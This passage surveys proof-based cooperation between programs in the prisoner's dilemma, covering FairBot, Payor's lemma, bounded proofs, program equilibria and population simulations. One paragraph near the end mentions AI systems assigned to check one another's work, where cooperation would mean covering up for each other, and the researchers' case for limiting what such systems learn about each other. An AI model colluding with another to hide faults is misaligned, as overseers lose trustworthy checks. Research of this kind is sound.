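The two programs look like mirror images, with C and D exchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that their searches will both succeed or both fail. Critch and colleagues considered the symmetry argument in 2022 and noted that exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the system codes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof about D might be slightly longer than the corresponding proof about C, and at some values of k only one of them would fit within the limit.

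Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building the symmetry into the system. Its only axiom about the two symbols for C and D is that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. If we swap the two symbols throughout a proof, the axioms of PA stay the same because they don't contain those symbols. The extra axiom becomes its mirror image, which is also an axiom, and each logical step remains valid. The result is a proof of the mirrored sentence with the same number of symbols.

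Sentences about programs need one more adjustment. Exchanging the symbols for C and D doesn't change a program's code number, so a sentence that used the code number of FairBot_k would still be about FairBot_k. The researchers therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the two symbols and evaluates to the program's code. Exchanging the symbols turns the expression for FairBot_k into the one for CupodBot with the same limit.

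FairBot_k searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot_k defects. These two statements are symmetric, so either both have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does.

- If both searches succeed, FairBot_k cooperates and CupodBot defects.
- If both fail, FairBot_k defects and CupodBot cooperates.

FairBot_k is unexploitable, so both searches must fail. The argument requires no estimate of any proof's length, so the result holds for every k.

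CupodBot cooperates, so the sentence FairBot_k tries to prove is true. But that sentence has no proof of at most k symbols, because such a proof would have to establish that CupodBot's search fails.

### Can a short proof show that a search fails?

The same difficulty arises whenever an opponent cooperates only because its own search fails. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. FairBot_k isn't CupodBot, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBot_k cooperates too if there is a proof within its own limit of k that CupodTrollBot cooperates. Otherwise, FairBot_k defects and earns 3.

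The system can prove that the search fails by checking every text of up to k symbols, but that proof is vastly longer than k. A FairBot could use it if its limit were vastly larger than its opponent's. With equal limits, FairBot_k needs a shorter proof.

A shortcut can't exist for every failed search. Consider a program that searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate, so the proof would have a false conclusion, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. The search therefore fails and the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and the search would have found it.

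A shortcut might still exist for a particular opponent such as CupodTrollBot, and whether it does is tied to an open question about consistency. If a contradiction had a proof in the system slightly shorter than k, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed, because anything follows from a contradiction in a few more lines. So a proof that the search fails also shows, with little extra work, that no contradiction has a proof of up to about k symbols.

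For any fixed n, the system can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction of length at most n. The bounded consistency problem is whether it can do so in about n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0. This bound doesn't rule out a proof of about n symbols, and according to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether one exists. The exact length matters because a program that stops searching at k symbols can't find a proof of 2k symbols.

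The twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program's match with its copy. Nine of these pairings depend on this problem, and FairBot_k plays in four of the nine. For these matches, the researchers proved what happens both when the required proof fits within the length limit and when it doesn't. PrudentBot uses PA+1 to get around a similar obstacle when proof length is unlimited.

FairBot_k's match with its copy doesn't run into this problem, because both programs cooperate when their searches succeed. Like the unlimited version, the bounded Löb argument never has to show that a search fails. Showing that a search succeeds takes far less work, because the system only has to check the one proof that the search finds.

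## Redefining FairBot so that the proof is shorter

Much of the bounded proof dealt with the auxiliary sentence ψ and with D3, the step in which a system proves that a proof exists. With a slightly different definition of FairBot, the proof that two copies cooperate uses neither. The definition comes from James Payor, a programmer and AI researcher who was dissatisfied with Löb's theorem as a model of how a player makes a choice. He states it as "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did".

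### Payor's lemma

The new proof rests on a lemma about any sentence x. If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic alone |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) puts the proof into words by letting x be "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls a group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever there is a proof that it will (□x → x). The assumption in line 3 is that the group cooperates if there is a proof that it is trustworthy. A group that cooperates is trustworthy (line 1), so a proof that it cooperates provides a proof that it is trustworthy (line 2). By the assumption, the group therefore cooperates if there is a proof that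 it will, which means it is trustworthy (line 4). This proves that the group is trustworthy, so by the assumption it cooperates.

We could have finished at line 4 by applying Löb's theorem. Payor's proof instead uses the lemma's premise a second time, so it needs neither D3 nor ψ. This works because the lemma's premise is stronger than that of Löb's theorem. Line 4 derives the premise of Löb's theorem from the lemma's premise, but the reverse derivation requires Löb's theorem itself.

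In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch estimates that the shorter proof takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The difference is much smaller if Löb's theorem is cited rather than proved, since the proof for two FairBots then takes only 5 lines.

Critch wanted the lemma for groups of programs. For three programs, let A, B and C be the statements that the first, second and third cooperate, and let E = A ∧ B ∧ C. The programs may use different proof systems, as long as each contains PA. Let ■P mean that P has a proof in all three systems. Each program cooperates if its own system proves ■E → E. Together, the three rules give ■(■E → E) → E. The symbol ■ satisfies D1 and D2 because provability in each of the three systems does, so the lemma applies with ■ in place of □, and PA proves E.

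Every program in this design must look for a proof about the same group. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor gives a version in which each program looks only for a proof about the effect of its own cooperation. For example, the program behind A cooperates if PA proves □A → (B ∧ C). He also describes a group that delegates the decision to a shared process, which activates if PA proves that everyone will cooperate if the process provably activates. This makes the proof very short, but he warns that a group relying on one process is easier to manipulate.

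### The two-player definition

For two players, let A again mean that player 1 cooperates and B that player 2 does. The new definition is

A ↔ □(□A → B).

Player 1 cooperates if and only if it is provable that, if player 1 provably cooperates, then player 2 cooperates. If player 2 follows the same rule, then B ↔ □(□B → A), and the proof of mutual cooperation takes six lines.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
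|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → (□B → A) | logic alone |
| 2 | □A → □(□B → A) | D1 and D2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□B → A) → B | player 2's code |
| 4 | □A → B | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□A → B) | D1, from line 4 |
| 6 | A | player 1's code, from line 5 |

The same proof with the players swapped gives B. If player 2 is an ordinary FairBot instead, line 4 describes its code, so the proof is even shorter.

The table method also shows how the new definition shortens the proof. Suppose player 1 defects at some level. Then □A → B is false at some lower level, so at that level □A is true and player 2 defects. This means □B → A is false at a level lower still, where player 1 must defect. But □A was true at the level where player 2 defected, so A is true at every level below it, and we have a contradiction after two steps. With the original definition, a defection by one player only leads to a defection by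 the other at a lower level, and we have to follow the chain down to level 0 to reach a contradiction. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* counts two steps for the new proof and four for a version of the old one that includes ψ. It treats each step as a simulation, so player 1 imagines player 2, who imagines player 1, and the reasoning stops there.

Without the □ before A, the rule would be A ↔ □(A → B), which is CIMCIC with no limit on proof length. Two copies of that program also cooperate, but the proof relies on player 1 cooperating only when there is a proof that it does. Payor objects that the proof shouldn't depend on this. A program might cooperate for some other reason that leaves no proof, and its opponent could then no longer prove A → B. With □A → B, the opponent only has to respond to cooperation that has a proof.

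### Cooperation as the absence of betrayal

A reading proposed on LessWrong makes the rule easier to follow. Player 2 *betrays* player 1 if player 2 defects even though PA proves that player 1 cooperates (□A ∧ ¬B). Player 2 doesn't betray player 1 exactly when □A → B is true, so the new rule is to cooperate if and only if PA proves that the opponent won't betray you.

Players who follow this rule never betray anyone. Suppose player 2 follows it and there is a proof that player 1 cooperates. A player who cooperates doesn't betray anyone, so there is a proof that player 1 doesn't betray player 2. Player 2 therefore cooperates. Player 1 can reason this way about player 2's code, conclude that player 2 won't betray it, and cooperate. This is the argument of lines 1 to 6 in words.

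"Betrayal" has a narrower meaning here than usual. DefectBot defects against the new program but doesn't betray it, because there is no proof that the new program cooperates. The new program still defects, because PA can't prove that DefectBot won't betray it. To prove that, PA would have to prove that the sentence A has no proof, and PA can't prove that of any sentence.

### Where Löb's theorem comes back

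Unlike FairBot's rule, the new rule mentions the player's own move, but PA still proves FairBot's formula, A ↔ □B, for the new program. A comment under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives the argument for each direction.

- **If B has a proof, the new program cooperates.** Anything implies a statement that has been proved, so □A → B has a proof too, and that is what the program looks for.
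- **If the new program cooperates, B has a proof.** The program has found a proof of □A → B. PA can check that proof and conclude from the code that the program cooperates, so A has a proof. By D3, □A then has a proof as well. Together with the proof of □A → B, it gives a proof of B.

This direction uses D3 but not Löb's theorem. The theorem comes in when we start with an ordinary FairBot, about which we know only that A ↔ □B, and try to show that it satisfies the new definition. We then need □(□A → B) → A. Replacing A with □B turns this into □(□□B → B) → □B. Since D3 gives □B → □□B, it is enough to have

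□(□B → B) → □B.

This is Löb's theorem for the sentence B, written as a single theorem of PA. So the two definitions are equivalent in PA, but only because PA proves Löb's theorem about itself. The new definition gives us directly what we can get from the old one only by using that theorem. Readers who already accept Löb's theorem gain no new program. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented the "Payorian FairBot" as a second kind of FairBot, but a July 2026 follow-up was titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

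Payor had a similar doubt while writing up his constructions. He noticed that the same device proves Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □P → P, and use the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence X with X ↔ □(X → P). If X is true, then X → P has a proof. By D3, X has a proof too, so P has one, and □P → P gives P. PA has now proved X → P, so it also proves □(X → P), which is equivalent to X. From X and X → P, it proves P.

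Let ψ be the sentence X → P in this argument. Then X is □ψ, so ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), which makes ψ the auxiliary sentence from the standard proof of Löb's theorem. CIMCIC's rule, A ↔ □(A → B), has the same form as the definition of X, so CIMCIC tries to prove ψ with B in place of P. Payor's rule adds one □. The redefined programs look for a proof of such a sentence, while an ordinary FairBot's code doesn't contain one.

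Payor first wrote that this had left him confused about whether he had avoided Löb's theorem. In a later edit, he said he thought his constructions were better founded than the Löbian ones, though he couldn't yet explain why.

### Do all such definitions coincide?

*Is there only one FairBot?* examines why people keep arriving at the same program. It gives a way to test a new definition by replacing A with □B in the condition and checking whether the result is equivalent to □B in provability logic. If it is, the uniqueness theorem for fixed points implies that the new program has FairBot's formula.

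In Slepnev's 2010 version, a program cooperates if it finds a proof that both players make the same move. Its rule is A ↔ □(A ↔ B), and replacing A with □B turns the condition into □(□B ↔ B). If PA proves B, it also proves □B, and hence □B ↔ B. Conversely, if PA proves □B ↔ B, it proves □B → B, and so B by Löb's theorem. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves that the condition is equivalent to □B, and Slepnev's program passes.

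| Cooperates if and only if PA proves | In words | Same formula as FairBot? |
|---|---|---|
| B | you cooperate | yes |
| A ↔ B | we make the same move | yes |
| A → B | if I cooperate, you do | yes |
| □A → B | if I provably cooperate, you do | yes |
| □B | you provably cooperate | no |

The last program, □□B, cooperates with its copy, as the table method showed, and is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, PA proves □B. PA is sound, so □B is true, which means that PA proves B. By soundness again, B is true.

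It still isn't equivalent to FairBot. As we saw earlier, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but not with □□B, and no modal agent can treat programs with equivalent formulas differently. A comment under the same post adds □□□B and every version with more boxes to the list of counterexamples, along with a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. So there are infinitely many inequivalent programs that cooperate with their copies and can't be exploited.

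### Safety, and what happens when proofs are limited

Since the new program has FairBot's formula, it is unexploitable too. A direct proof is still useful, because one of its steps fails when we limit the length of proofs.

1. Suppose the new program cooperates. It has then found a proof of □A → B.
2. The search that found this proof was finite, so PA can check it and prove A. Hence □A is true.
3. PA is sound, so □A → B is true.
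4. Therefore B is true, and the opponent cooperates.

Some readers of Critch's post were uneasy about this kind of rule. The implication □A → B also holds when A has no proof, so a program that could prove its own cooperation unprovable would cooperate whatever the opponent does. The reply under the post explains that this never happens when proofs can be any length, because PA can't prove any sentence unprovable. But PA can prove that some sentences have no proof of at most k characters.

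Suppose we limit both searches, with n characters for the proof that the program looks for and k for the proof mentioned inside it:

A ↔ □_n(□_k A → B).

Let the opponent be DefectBot, so that B is false. The program now looks for a proof that A has no proof of at most k characters. No such proof of A exists. If one did, the program would cooperate, but it cooperates only after finding a proof that A has no proof that short, and a sound system can't prove a false statement. PA can confirm that A has no such proof by checking every text of up to k characters. If n is large enough to fit the whole check, the program finds it, cooperates with DefectBot and earns 0. Step 2 of the safety argument fails because A is true and provable, but only by a proof longer than k characters.

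Even for k = 1,000, such an exhaustive check would need a limit n far larger than any real program could handle. But a theorem that holds "for all sufficiently large n" covers limits of this size, and there may be shorter proofs.

A mismatch can also do harm at ordinary sizes. Suppose k is 10, n is a million, and the opponent is FairBot_10, which cooperates if it finds a proof of A of at most 10 characters. "If A has a proof of at most 10 characters, FairBot_10 cooperates" follows directly from FairBot_10's code, and a million characters should be plenty to prove it, so the new program cooperates. But no proof of A fits into 10 characters, so FairBot_10 defects.

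We can restore step 2 by making k larger than n. If a program has found a proof of n characters, then a proof that it cooperates takes roughly E(n) characters, where E(n) is the number of characters needed to prove that a proof of length n exists. If k is at least that large, □_k A is true whenever the program cooperates, and the safety argument works. But the cooperation argument requires n to be larger than k, because its line 2 turns a proof of A with k characters into a slightly longer proof of □_k B → A, which player 2 has to find within n characters. No fixed pair of limits satisfies both requirements, so we can't use both arguments for the same program, though some such programs might still work.

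Payor suggested a way around this in a comment under Critch's post. His program looks for longer and longer proofs, and the limit inside the statement grows with them. At stage i, it looks for a proof of at most i characters that the opponent cooperates if A has a proof of at most i + C characters, where C is a constant. If it finds a short proof, its own cooperation also has a short proof, so the condition inside the statement is true. Payor claims that two such programs cooperate once their overall limits are large enough, but he gives no full proof. His constant also looks too small. It has to cover E(i), which is probably a multiple of i, so the extra allowance would have to grow with i.

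In the same discussion, Critch offered his own conjecture, which is roughly that if x has a short proof of being equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x would make x true", then x has a proof of medium length. He added that he hadn't worked out the calculations. A bounded version would be useful because the six-line proof never uses D3, so E(n), which was the hardest part of the Lean formalization, matters for the safety argument but not for cooperation.

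### Replacing proof with high probability

People who rely on each other seldom have proofs about each other, so it would be useful to replace "PA proves that you cooperate" with "you very probably cooperate". Löb's theorem no longer holds after this change, and *Comparing Payor & Löb* explains why we shouldn't expect it to. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if x has a proof, then x" only when it proves x. But someone can be confident that their beliefs about a lottery ticket are accurate without believing that the ticket will win.

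Payor's lemma looks more promising. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, Demski (2023) reads □x as "x has probability above c", for some fixed c such as 0.9. D1 still holds if the system assigns probability 1 to whatever it proves. D2 fails because when "if P then Q" and P each have probability just above 0.9, the probability of Q may be only just above 0.8, and this lower bound falls further each time we repeat the step.

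The proof of Payor's lemma uses D2 only once, to get from x → (□x → x) to □x → □(□x → x). The system has proved the first formula outright, so □x → x is at least as probable as x. This step therefore needs only a weaker rule: if the system proves P → Q, it proves □P → □Q. The other five lines of the proof are unchanged.

Demski didn't regard this as final. The system has to reason about the probabilities it assigns to its own sentences, including sentences such as "the probability of this sentence is below 0.5". He couldn't show that his rules are consistent with the usual laws of probability.

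Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to fill this gap with a logic that Christiano had proposed in 2012 and that was known to be consistent. He also gave a group version in which each member has its own threshold for cooperating. If the thresholds are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, evidence that passes 0.9 satisfies every member.

Kumar's argument assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the system proves it. Demski replied in a comment that this is false in Christiano's logic. Let L be the sentence "L has a probability below 1". If L had a probability below 1, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, which is L itself. So L must have probability 1, which makes it false, and the system doesn't prove it. Kumar uses the assumption to derive both rules that the lemma needs, so his proof doesn't establish either. He later added a note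 to the top of his post calling its framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, though he stood by some of the intuitions. Even if someone repaired the proof, no program could compute the probabilities it requires, as Kumar points out.

Another comment under Kumar's post is about members who cooperate with high probability, rather than with certainty, once their condition is met. If each of three members cooperates with a probability above 0.9, all three do so with a probability above 0.7. The argument then shows only that the group assigns a high probability to its own cooperation. Demski notes that how well this predicts actual cooperation depends on how accurate the group's probabilities are.

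In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, written two years after these attempts, Demski still thinks Payor's lemma is the better starting point for a probabilistic theory. But the rule it supports is written for a game in which someone has already decided what counts as cooperation, and he hasn't found a way to turn that rule into a general procedure for making decisions.

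## Deciding whether FairBot is a good program to submit

Whether FairBot is a good program to submit depends on what the other player might submit. FairBot's code contains no payoffs, so we can't judge that from its code alone.

### Two FairBots are an equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed the standard test in 2004. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Suppose player 2 has submitted FairBot, and player 1 is considering some program X. There are three cases:

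- If X defects, FairBot defects too, because it is unexploitable. Player 1 earns 1.
- If X cooperates and PA proves that it does, FairBot cooperates. Player 1 earns 2.
- If X cooperates but PA can't prove it, FairBot defects. Player 1 earns 0, as CupodBot did.

No program earns more than 2 against FairBot, and FairBot earns 2 against itself. The same is true with the players swapped, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium. Two copies of FairBot_k also form a program equilibrium if k is large enough for them to cooperate.

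Critch words the definition more strictly, requiring that any switch *lower* the player's payoff. Two FairBots fail that test, since a player who switches to CooperateBot still earns 2. The difference matters if players change their programs over time, because either FairBot player can switch to CooperateBot without losing anything, and DefectBot can then exploit CooperateBot.

Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection. DefectBot defects whatever program player 1 submits, so player 1 earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if two fixed moves are an equilibrium of the original game, the programs that always make those moves are a program equilibrium.

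A player who doesn't know which equilibrium the other has in mind still has a reason to choose FairBot. Against DefectBot, FairBot earns 1, the most any program can. Against another FairBot, it earns 2, while DefectBot would earn 1. If these were the only two programs anyone might submit, FairBot would never do worse than DefectBot and would sometimes do better.

### Why not defect at the last moment?

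Critch considers an objection to this reasoning. Two FairBots run on separate computers in separate rooms and will print their moves at the same time. The first has found its proof and is about to print C. Nothing the second prints can now affect the first, so it seems the second should print D and earn 3 instead of 2. D also appears to be the right choice under causal decision theory, in which acts are evaluated by their effects.

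Critch replies that this outcome is logically impossible. The first FairBot is about to print C because it has proved that the second's code returns C. If that code returned D, the first FairBot would print D too. Changing the second program's move therefore also changes the first's, which the objection treats as fixed.

Showing that an outcome is logically impossible is not enough to answer the objection. FairBot's code also makes it logically impossible for FairBot to defect against CooperateBot, yet we can sensibly say that defecting would have earned 3, because another program, such as DefectBot, does earn 3 against CooperateBot. Critch's stronger claim, that no program earns 3 against FairBot, does answer the objection.

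It also suggests a simpler reply. We are assessing the choice of a program, which the player makes before the exchange of source code. A player who adds a final line that prints D has submitted a different program. The other FairBot reads that line, finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so the player gets 1. Because the submitted text causes the opponent's move, even someone who cares only about effects should prefer FairBot's text to the altered one. Adding the line would help the player only if the opponent had read the program without it.

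Critch compares the situation to Newcomb's problem, as do Barasz and colleagues. In that puzzle, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the second one. The contents are fixed before you choose, and philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes. The player who submits FairBot avoids this dispute by acting before the prediction. The dispute would return for a program that weighed up its own final move after the exchange, but FairBot doesn't do this.

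### The missed gain against CooperateBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, and DefectBot earns 3. This difference matters more when CooperateBots are common. Suppose a share c of the possible opponents are CooperateBots and the rest are FairBots. FairBot earns 2 against all of them. DefectBot earns 3 against each CooperateBot and 1 against each FairBot, which is 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c on average, so it does better than FairBot when more than half of the opponents are CooperateBots.

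Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra point against CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it *and* PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects and earns 3. FairBot meets the second condition because PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. PA can confirm that this proof exists, so only the first condition remains. PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate by the same argument as two FairBots, and so do two PrudentBots. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable.

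Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent needs some test like the one against DefectBot if it is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Suppose an agent checks only how its opponent plays against it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. PA proves the same of CooperateBot, so the agent can't tell the two apart and cooperates with both.

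Barasz and colleagues think it is desirable to exploit a program that always cooperates, and they suspect that people who disagree are picturing CooperateBot as a trusting person. They ask us to imagine having a cold and deciding whether to go out and infect our friends. The virus could mutate and put us in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is in CooperateBot's position, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it. If we did care about the virus, our payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. They also quote the economist Ken Binmore, who held that rational behavior should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents".

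I see nothing wrong with this as an account of a single match, because the payoffs already include everything the players care about. The better argument for FairBot comes from matches against other opponents. TitForTatBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study, simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with FairBot, and both earn 2. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against PrudentBot, and both earn 1. PrudentBot therefore earns one point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and one point less against each TitForTatBot. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a third party can punish a program for how it plays in another match. They expect that contrived examples won't arise naturally, but TitForTatBot doesn't seem especially contrived.

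A limit on proof length also hurts PrudentBot more than FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues find that when PrudentBot and its opponent both have the limit k, the outcomes of its matches with FairBot_k and its own copy depend on the bounded consistency problem, the open question of how briefly a system can prove that it has no short contradiction. If the required proofs don't fit within k, PrudentBot and its opponent defect in both matches. PrudentBot would still exploit CooperateBot, but it would lose the cooperation that made it better than DefectBot. FairBot_k's cooperation with its copy doesn't depend on this open question.

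### Eight programs in competition

To see which programs players might settle on, Duclaux and colleagues worked out every match among eight programs. Their payoffs differ from those used so far: 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The eight include CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot_k, CupodBot and TitForTatBot. The other three also simulate their opponents:

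- DBot makes the opposite of the move that its opponent makes against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a program that simply simulates its opponent and copies the result.

Players could choose a program at random, with any probabilities. This gives infinitely many equilibria, but they are all blends of 21 "extreme" ones, which fall into three groups.

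| Chance of mutual cooperation | Extreme equilibria | Programs that each player uses | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | FairBot_k, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 2 |
| 11/18 | 1 | CooperateBot, OBot and EBot | 3/2 |
| 0 | 4 | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot_k with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. The 1/9 bound follows from the payoffs. Let c, t and f be the probabilities with which one player submits CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and FairBot_k. The other player earns 2 by cooperating, so no alternative may earn more than 2.

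DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against the other two, for an average of 3c. This can't exceed 2, so c is at most 2/3. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 by exploiting TitForTatBot, and nothing against FairBot_k, for an average of 2c + 3t. Since c + t + f = 1, this stays at or below 2 only if t is at most 2f. When c is 2/3, t and f add up to 1/3, so f must be at least 1/9.

FairBot_k therefore makes it safe for a player to submit the more trusting programs some of the time. Without it, the other player could profit by submitting DefectBot or OBot.

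Players may never reach an equilibrium even if one exists, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations. Programs met at random, and a program's share grew whenever it earned more than the population's average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, FairBot_k survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. It survived alone in 8 and with just one of the other two in the remaining 37. FairBot_k's final share ranged from about 15% to 100%.

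The results held up fairly well when the researchers changed the list of programs. Removing CupodBot did not change the rate of full cooperation, and adding two "troll" programs reduced it to 97.5%. One troll defects only against FairBot_k and cooperates with every other program, including DefectBot. DefectBot therefore earns 3 against it, while FairBot_k earns 0. If FairBot_k becomes rare in a population of mostly DefectBot and OBot, it recovers very slowly, and 23 populations were still defecting at the end of the longest simulations. When the researchers also added CIMCIC and its mirror image, every population cooperated again. The troll doesn't recognise CIMCIC, which survived alongside FairBot_k in all of them.

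The outcomes of two of FairBot_k's matches, against DBot and EBot, depend on the bounded consistency problem. The figures above assume that FairBot_k can't find the proofs it needs to cooperate in those matches. When the simulations assumed that it can, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation with the original eight programs, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulations ended.

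These results favour FairBot_k, but none of the lists included PrudentBot. In the equilibrium with 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 FairBot, and with no limit on proof length, PrudentBot would earn 3, 0 and 2 against them respectively. That averages about 2.2, so PrudentBot would spread. It would gain no advantage in a population of FairBots alone. The starting populations were also drawn so that every mixture of the eight programs was equally likely, and real programmers are unlikely to choose programs that way.

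### When programs know their opponent only partly

FairBot needs its opponent's exact source code. Duclaux and colleagues asked what happens when a program instead receives a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. For each program on the list, their modified FairBot_k searches for a proof that the program will cooperate with it. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it found a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold, which they call its caution.

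This program can be exploited. Suppose its caution is 0.8, and it receives a list that assigns a probability of 0.8 to its own copy and 0.2 to DefectBot. It cooperates, and if the opponent is DefectBot, it earns −1.

The researchers applied the same change to all eight programs and varied how much the lists revealed. They measured this "transparency" as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes on average, from 0 (no information) to 1 (certainty). They made identities uncertain either by mixing up programs that behave alike or by mixing up those with similar code. In both cases, full cooperation became possible only above a threshold, shown below.

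| Caution | Threshold when similar behavior causes confusion | Threshold when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges, where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time. More cautious programs need more information, and a program that requires certainty cooperates only at full transparency. The clean thresholds depend on the same assumption about short proofs as the main results. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but it also occurs at some lower levels and not others.

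A theorem in the same paper shows why information about the opponent matters. If each player can always replace a program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the opponent can't respond to the change, so defecting gains a point or more, just as in the ordinary game. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium outcome if players choose their programs without randomizing. Information about a program therefore isn't enough if it reveals nothing about the program's move in the match. For example, a player who sees only how a program behaves in a set of tests can't rule out that it behaves differently in the match.

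Cooperation between the players may also be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI systems that people assign to check one another's work, where mutual cooperation would mean covering up for each other. In that setting, their results support limiting what the systems can learn about each other.

### A version that is easy to run

Caspar Oesterheld's *ε-grounded FairBot*, from 2019, replaces FairBot_k's impractically long search with simulation. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program on its own source code and copies the resulting move. The chance of cooperating immediately prevents the endless simulation mentioned at the start.

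Let ε be 0.05, and let the program play against its copy. The program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates its copy, which also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates the program again, and so on. Eventually one of these runs cooperates without simulating anything, and each run above it copies that move. The program therefore always cooperates with its copy, after an average of 1/0.05 = 20 nested runs, counting the first. It needs more than 100 runs in about 0.6% of matches.

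| | FairBot_k, with k large | ε-grounded FairBot, with ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Against its copy | cooperates | cooperates, after 20 runs on average |
| Against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates |
| Against DefectBot | always defects | cooperates 5% of the time |
| Work against DefectBot | checks every text of up to k characters | runs DefectBot at most once |
| Needs random numbers | no | yes |

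The drawback of this speed is that DefectBot can exploit the program 5% of the time. With the payoffs used before the eight-program study, the program earns 0.95 on average against DefectBot, where FairBot earns 1. DefectBot earns 1.10, well below the 2 from mutual cooperation, so the ε-grounded program and its copy form a program equilibrium. In general, a program that always defects earns 1 + 2ε against it, so the equilibrium holds as long as ε is at most 1/2. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses different payoffs.

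The two kinds of FairBot also cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement that the ε-grounded program cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded program then cooperates too, either immediately or by copying FairBot's move. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □P → P, and Löb's theorem gives P. However, the ε-grounded program loses its speed advantage in this match because it usually has to run FairBot's proof search.

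The ε-grounded program doesn't always defect against DefectBot, so PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with it: accepting opponents that defect against DefectBot with a high enough probability, such as 0.95. With that change, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded program cooperate and form an equilibrium. Players who want to cooperate therefore don't have to agree on one of the four in advance. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four because it accepts only exact copies of itself.

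The ε-grounded version looks like the better choice for someone who has to submit a working program today, provided that the rules allow randomness and a small risk of exploitation is acceptable. If the opponent runs forever, the simulation would too, unless the rules set a time limit and a default move.

### Programs that language models read and write

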